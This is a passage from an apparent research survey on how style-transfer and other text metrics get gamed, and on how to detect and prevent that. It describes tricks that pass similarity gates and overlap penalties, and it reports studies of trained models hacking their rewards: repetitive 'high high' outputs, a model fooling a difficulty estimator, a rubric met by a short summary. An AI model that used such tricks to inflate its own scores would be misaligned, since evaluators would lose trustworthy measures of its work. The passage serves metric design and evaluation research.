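According to *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021), researchers found in 2019 that the unchanged input got the highest BLEU score in sentiment transfer. *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (2019) reports that human-written rewrites scored poorly on two automatic metrics. *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019) reports that a system with a built-in style classifier could use a simple procedure to manipulate both BLEU and classifier accuracy.

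However, a tiny edit is not always a cheat. Deleting a swear word can produce a good rewrite, unlike adding "Arr" to office English. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), the web page of a competition on removing abusive language, lists two trivial baselines, one that returns the input and one that deletes every word on a list of toxic terms.

### Getting round thresholds and overlap checks

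A system gains nothing by keeping more of the meaning than a gate's threshold requires. If the input gives a day, a time and a room, leaving out the room might lower the meaning score from 0.90 to 0.78. With a gate at 0.75, the output still passes without penalty and has space for another catchphrase. The system could also write ten versions and return the passing one with the highest pirate-style score. This selection favours outputs with mistakenly high meaning scores, because they can lose more of the message and still pass.

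*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes a milder form of selection. The system generated three candidates for each input and kept the one with the highest sentence-level product of scores, the competition's metric, calculated with a human reference. Choosing the best of three raises the average score even if the candidates' scores differ only because of errors in the scorers.

Rewording the catchphrase, as in the earlier change from "scurvy" to "mangy", avoids an exact-match overlap penalty just as easily.

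A system can also exploit the meaning score. The output "The meeting be moved to Tuesday" names a different day from the input but shares most of its words, so a score based on similarity may barely fall.

### Separating style change from content change

Pauli and colleagues tested how well meaning scores detect such errors (another version of their study is titled *Mind the Style Gap*). They began with existing collections of human ratings, which they suspected made similarity metrics look better than they are because the successful outputs happened to stay close to the source.

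They therefore built a test set of 500 rewrites, two per source sentence, in which similarity to the source would mislead. One rewrite keeps the content but changes the style and wording a lot. The other changes the style less and stays closer to the source, but contains a deliberate error, such as a swapped detail, an omission or an invented fact. In one source sentence, the president of China has lunch with the president of Brazil. In the bolder rewrite, the two presidents strengthen their ties over lunch, while the closer one replaces the Brazilian president with the first lady.

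The researchers wrote 100 of the rewrites by hand to change sentiment or remove abuse. GPT-4o-mini generated the other 400 to make text more catchy, polite, persuasive or formal. Three people rated every rewrite for style and content on a five-point scale. Their agreement on content was 0.768, where 1 is perfect. The average style rating was 4.27, so most rewrites succeeded on style and differed mainly in content.

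The table gives each metric's correlation with the human ratings of content. The first two columns are averages over existing datasets, and the last covers the whole new test set. All the metrics compare the output with the source.

| Metric | Existing system outputs | Existing human rewrites | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore, which compares word embeddings | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
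| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| BLEURT, a trained similarity metric | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval, which compares answers to questions | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

On existing system outputs, BERTScore and BLEURT agreed with human ratings better than the judge did, and cosine similarity was nearly as good. On the new test set, cosine similarity did not correlate with the human ratings, and BLEU correlated negatively. For the sentiment task alone, the correlations were −0.82 for BLEU and −0.50 for cosine similarity, so people tended to give higher content ratings to the rewrites that these metrics scored lower.

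The negative values are partly a product of the design, since the researchers deliberately made the faulty rewrite more similar to the source. They show that a similarity metric with a good correlation on existing data can still favour a system that keeps the wording and changes a fact, though not that similarity usually fails on ordinary outputs. The judge's 0.82 is also limited evidence, because the test set was not designed to include recited training lines or stacked keywords. In Zhu's earthquake example, a different judge gave full marks for intent to an output packed with a character's markers.

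### Consequences for a gate

A gate built on such a similarity metric can accept a wrong output while rejecting the correct one. Suppose the correct rewrite, "Arr, we be gatherin' Friday instead, lads", has an embedding similarity of 0.70 to the input about the meeting, and the wrong version, with Tuesday, has 0.93. At a threshold of 0.75, only the wrong version passes. No other threshold helps, because any value low enough to admit the correct version also admits the wrong one.

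A similarity gate would still reject recited lines on other subjects, such as Output 2, but it is a poor test of whether a close rewrite is accurate. It also favours systems that make few changes, much as Han's meaning score rose when a model changed less of its input.

The problem affects metrics in current use. The 2025 detoxification competition measured meaning with LaBSE, the sentence embedding that Pauli and colleagues used for cosine similarity. On their 50 detoxification samples, LaBSE similarity had a correlation with the human ratings of −0.13 when they compared the output with the source and −0.16 when they compared it with a human rewrite. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero, so using the human rewrite as a reference did not solve the problem.

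Pauli and colleagues also propose a metric that takes the requested style into account. A small language model reads the source sentence with three different instructions: to rewrite it in the style, to paraphrase it or to repeat it. For each token of the output, the model gives a probability under each instruction, and the two scores are:

content = average over tokens of log(highest of the three probabilities)

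style = average over tokens of (probability under "rewrite" − higher of the other two)

A token that is improbable under all three instructions lowers the content score, since neither the style nor the source explains it. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the content score correlated at 0.57 with the human ratings on the new test set, well above the similarity metrics' correlations but below that of the much larger judge. On the sentiment task, the content score's correlation was close to zero.

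The style formula might also help against Output 4. The copied words are most probable under "repeat", so they should add nothing to the style score or even lower it, and only the pirate's cry should raise it. Nobody appears to have tested the formula on a copied source with a catchphrase. On the new test set, the formula's correlation with human style ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.63 for the Llama judge.

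### Training on the score

A system that is only evaluated with the metric may exploit one of these weaknesses by chance, but training a model to raise the score is in effect a search for them.

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to rewrite English sentences to make them harder for programs to translate. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms, covering translation difficulty, length, similarity to the source and two measures of grammar. The similarity term was +0.5 if the rewrite's embedding similarity to the source was at least 0.70, and −0.5 otherwise.

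An earlier version of the reward kept rising as similarity approached 1, which encouraged the model to make only minimal edits, and training collapsed sooner. The fixed threshold removed the incentive to copy, but it also removed any reward for preserving meaning beyond a similarity of 0.70. The model could also offset the penalty for missing the threshold. With the published weights, missing it lowers the reward by 0.8, and a further drop of 0.16 in estimated translation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the reward by the same amount.

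At step 2,000 of training, the most common word pair in the outputs occurred 30 times, about the same as in the original text. At step 3,500, the pair "high high" occurred 1,965 times. Zogaj and colleagues therefore monitored grammar, naturalness and common word pairs instead of choosing the version with the best reward. The version they chose reduced average translation quality from 0.63 to 0.48 without collapsing.

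Another version was trained to score well on a program that estimates translation difficulty from the source sentence alone. It got the best score from that program, but its sentences were no harder to translate. Their actual translations scored 0.66 on average, slightly better than translations of the originals.

*ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes the gaming of a metric that included no similarity score. A model trained to write scientific abstracts received a mark for each required attribute, such as the research area, the organism and the type of data. It learned to produce a very short summary that mentioned every attribute and earned 8 out of 8. The rubric checked each attribute separately, and no item required the length, detail or style of an abstract.

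### Three automatic checks on Nordic language models

Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, used automatic checks to look for this kind of exploitation. They trained models to continue sentences grammatically in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. The reward came mainly from a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, with a smaller part for varied vocabulary. They flagged a trained model if any of these checks failed:

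- Parser gap: the share of sentences that the reward parser accepts exceeds the quality score from an independent parser by more than 0.20.
- Vocabulary variety: the average share of different words in a moving window of 20 words falls by more than 0.10 from the untrained model.
- Repetition: more than 15 per cent of the four-word sequences in a continuation are repeats.

These are the Danish results for their own method, SAGA, and three others, with one set of prompts:

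| Model | Accepted by reward parser | Accepted by independent parser | Parser gap | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.0% | 86.5% | – | 0.899 |
| DPO | 73.5% | 88.0% | 0.226 (flagged) | 0.899 |
| GRPO | 88.5% | 86.5% | 0.202 (flagged) | 0.899 |
| sDPO, which weights pairs by score | 85.0% | 88.0% | 0.175 | 0.902 |
| SAGA, after four rounds | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.072 | 0.913 |

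The GRPO results show why a second scorer is useful. Success measured by the reward parser rose by 8.5 points, while success measured by the independent parser did not change. The vocabulary check missed this difference because variety stayed at 0.899.

The vocabulary limit also missed another Danish model, which was trained on the parser reward without the term for varied words. Its variety fell from 0.903 to 0.831, a drop within the limit of 0.10, and only the parser gap flagged it. The limit did catch a model trained on pass-or-fail verdicts, whose variety fell to 0.66, but the parser gap caught that model too.

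The parser gap also has weaknesses. It flagged the DPO model, which did worse than the untrained model on the reward parser and slightly better on the independent one, a pattern that doesn't suggest the model was exploiting its reward. The researchers give no gap for the untrained Danish model, so the gap of 0.226 may not be an increase.

In Icelandic, the gap was already 0.465 before training, because the independent parser was trained on texts from the 10th to 18th centuries. The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a comparison, flagging a model if it did better than the untrained model on the reward parser and worse on the independent one. GRPO and sDPO both met this condition, though GRPO fell by only one percentage point on the independent parser. The model from a second round of SAGA also met it, with 85.4 per cent on the reward parser (up from 70.4) and 72.0 on the independent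 one (down from 75.8). The researchers did not flag that model, although they recommended stopping after one round.

For style transfer, the comparison with an untrained model seems more useful than any of the exact limits. None of the three checks would reliably detect a model that outputs a different memorised pirate line each time, because even an independent style scorer would probably give authentic lines high scores.

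### A score that must pass gaming tests

Bajemon and Rochet (2026), in *Scoring Without the Engine*, made resistance to gaming a condition for accepting a score in the first place. They work at TW3 Partners, a company, and their score rates web pages from 0 to 100 as possible sources for AI search engines. It uses eleven text features and does not query a search engine. To be accepted, a version of the score had to pass five tests:

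1. Stuffing a page with keywords must not raise its score.
2. Repeating an edit that the score is meant to reward, such as adding quotations, must not lower the score by more than 0.5 points at any step.
3. Eight doses of such an edit must not earn more than three times as much as one dose.
4. Duplicating the whole text must not gain more than 2 points.
5. The correlation between score and length must stay between −0.35 and 0.35.

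When the researchers tested edits, they subtracted the effect of adding neutral filler of the same length, so that a score could not pass or fail just because an edit made the page longer. They chose between versions on 250 pages and confirmed the choice on another 250. The confirmation was worthwhile because one simple baseline passed all five tests on the first set but failed two on the second.

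Only one of the versions they fitted passed every test. Others agreed better with published data on which edits help a page, but failed the second test. The other four tests eliminated none, so the choice depended on the second test's limit of 0.5 points. Any limit from about 0.4 to just under 0.7 would have given the same result.

The accepted score then went through a larger set of attacks on 500 pages:

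| Edit | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Light keyword stuffing | −2.8 |
| Heavy keyword stuffing | −13.0 |
| Duplicating the text | −2.9 |
| Heavy stuffing and duplication | −16.4 |
| Heavy stuffing and heavy use of quotations | −3.1 |
| Quotations, one dose | +6.1 |
| Quotations, eight doses | +3.5 |

The largest gain from any single rewarded edit was 6.1 points, and larger doses raised the score less. This is partly because the score takes the square root of each feature before adding them, so each further increase counts for less. But a weighted sum still lets one property make up for another, as it does in style transfer. Adding quotations to a heavily stuffed page reduced its loss from 13.0 points to 3.1.

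The score failed to detect attacks that the researchers had not used in designing it, including injected links, scattered keywords and padding with stock phrases. On all three, it did no better than chance at telling attacked pages from pages with neutral filler. A simple count of repeated words detected injected links and scattered keywords fairly well, and also beat the score on heavy keyword stuffing.

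Bajemon and Rochet also found a programming error in their stuffing test. It had put a space between every two characters, so the test had been adding single letters instead of keywords. One rejected version had appeared to reward stuffing, but its score fell by 10.3 points when the test used real keywords. That version still failed another test, so the final choice did not change.

The score resisted gaming but was a poor predictor of how prominently search engines cited a page, with a rank correlation of only 0.11. It rewards quotations, statistics and cited sources, but these did not increase a page's citations on any of ten families of engines.

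### A test procedure for style metrics

The same approach can be adapted to style transfer. Before scoring any real system, the evaluator prepares dummy outputs for the test inputs, together with human rewrites that no system or scorer has seen in training, and writes down how each should rank. The evaluator then rejects or repairs any metric that gives a different order.

The last column gives the source of each test. The sources supply the dummies and, in some cases, results for them. Using the expected ranks as conditions for accepting a style metric is an inference from Bajemon and Rochet's work on web pages.

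| Test output | Required result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrite | Ranks first | Krishna and colleagues scored one for comparison |
| Unchanged source | Well below the human rewrite | PAN; Krishna and colleagues |
| Random training line | Well below the human rewrite | Krishna and colleagues |
| Mixture of copies and random lines | No higher than the better of the two alone | Inferred from Krishna and colleagues |
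| Keyword stack | Below the human rewrite, with no gain from further keywords | Adapted from Bajemon and Rochet |
| Source plus catchphrase | Below the human rewrite | Trick reported by Pauli and colleagues |
| Source plus reworded catchphrase | Below the human rewrite | Inferred |
| Close rewrite with one wrong fact | Below the human rewrite | Pauli and colleagues |

Held-out lines by the real author or character are also useful, but they need a separate test because they have no matching input and so cannot get a meaningful composite score. They can show whether the style scorer scores training lines higher than new authentic ones, and how much repetition is normal for the speaker.

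The procedure is demanding, as the pirate outputs show when the faithful rewrite is used in place of the human one. When the output is the source plus the catchphrase, all six simple formulas fail, and Krishna and colleagues' product J passes narrowly at best. The gated score with an overlap penalty passes this test but fails once the catchphrase is reworded. If no available metric passes, the evaluator can publish the component scores separately.

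The evaluator should choose the formula and threshold on one part of the test set and confirm them on another, as Bajemon and Rochet did. Their programming error is a good reason to read some of the dummy outputs before trusting the results. The required differences should also be larger than the margin of error. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* cites earlier work in which the best systems were sometimes within the margin of error of one another.

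If a model trains on the metric, the evaluator should repeat the tests with new dummies based on what the model has started to do. For Zogaj and colleagues' model, one such dummy would be a sentence that repeats "high". Keeping a second style scorer out of training and model selection would also help, as the independent parser did in the Danish experiment. Both suggestions are inferences, since neither study dealt with style transfer.

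### What to publish with the composite

Readers need the style, meaning and fluency scores for each output, as well as the averages, so that they can recompute the composite with another formula or order of calculation. If the metric has a gate, the report should also give the pass rate. Otherwise readers can only estimate how many outputs passed, as in Zhu's study. Both recommendations are inferences from the difficulty of interpreting published averages.

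Reporting results at several thresholds would show whether the ranking depends on the threshold chosen, as it did for Zhu's two best systems. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* describes a related 2019 proposal by Mir and colleagues to compare systems at specific points on a plot of the trade-off between scores.

The report should also state how much each system's output overlaps with its training data and its prompt, alongside the same figures for held-out authentic text. It should give the minimum length that counts as a match and include a measure that detects reworded copying. These measures come from the studies of copying discussed earlier, but the recommendation to report them with every style score is an inference.

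Human ratings have the clearest precedent. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic leaderboard that was available during the competition, but the final ranking used human judgements of a sample of the outputs. In 2025 the organisers provided a second leaderboard based on language-model judges, according to *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025).

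Publishing the individual ratings lets other researchers test new metrics on them. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) describes such a release from the detoxification competition, with 16,600 input-output pairs from 20 systems in nine languages. Native speakers judged fluency, whether the rewrite kept the meaning, and which of the two texts was more toxic. They saw the texts in random order, so they could not favour the rewrite because of its position.
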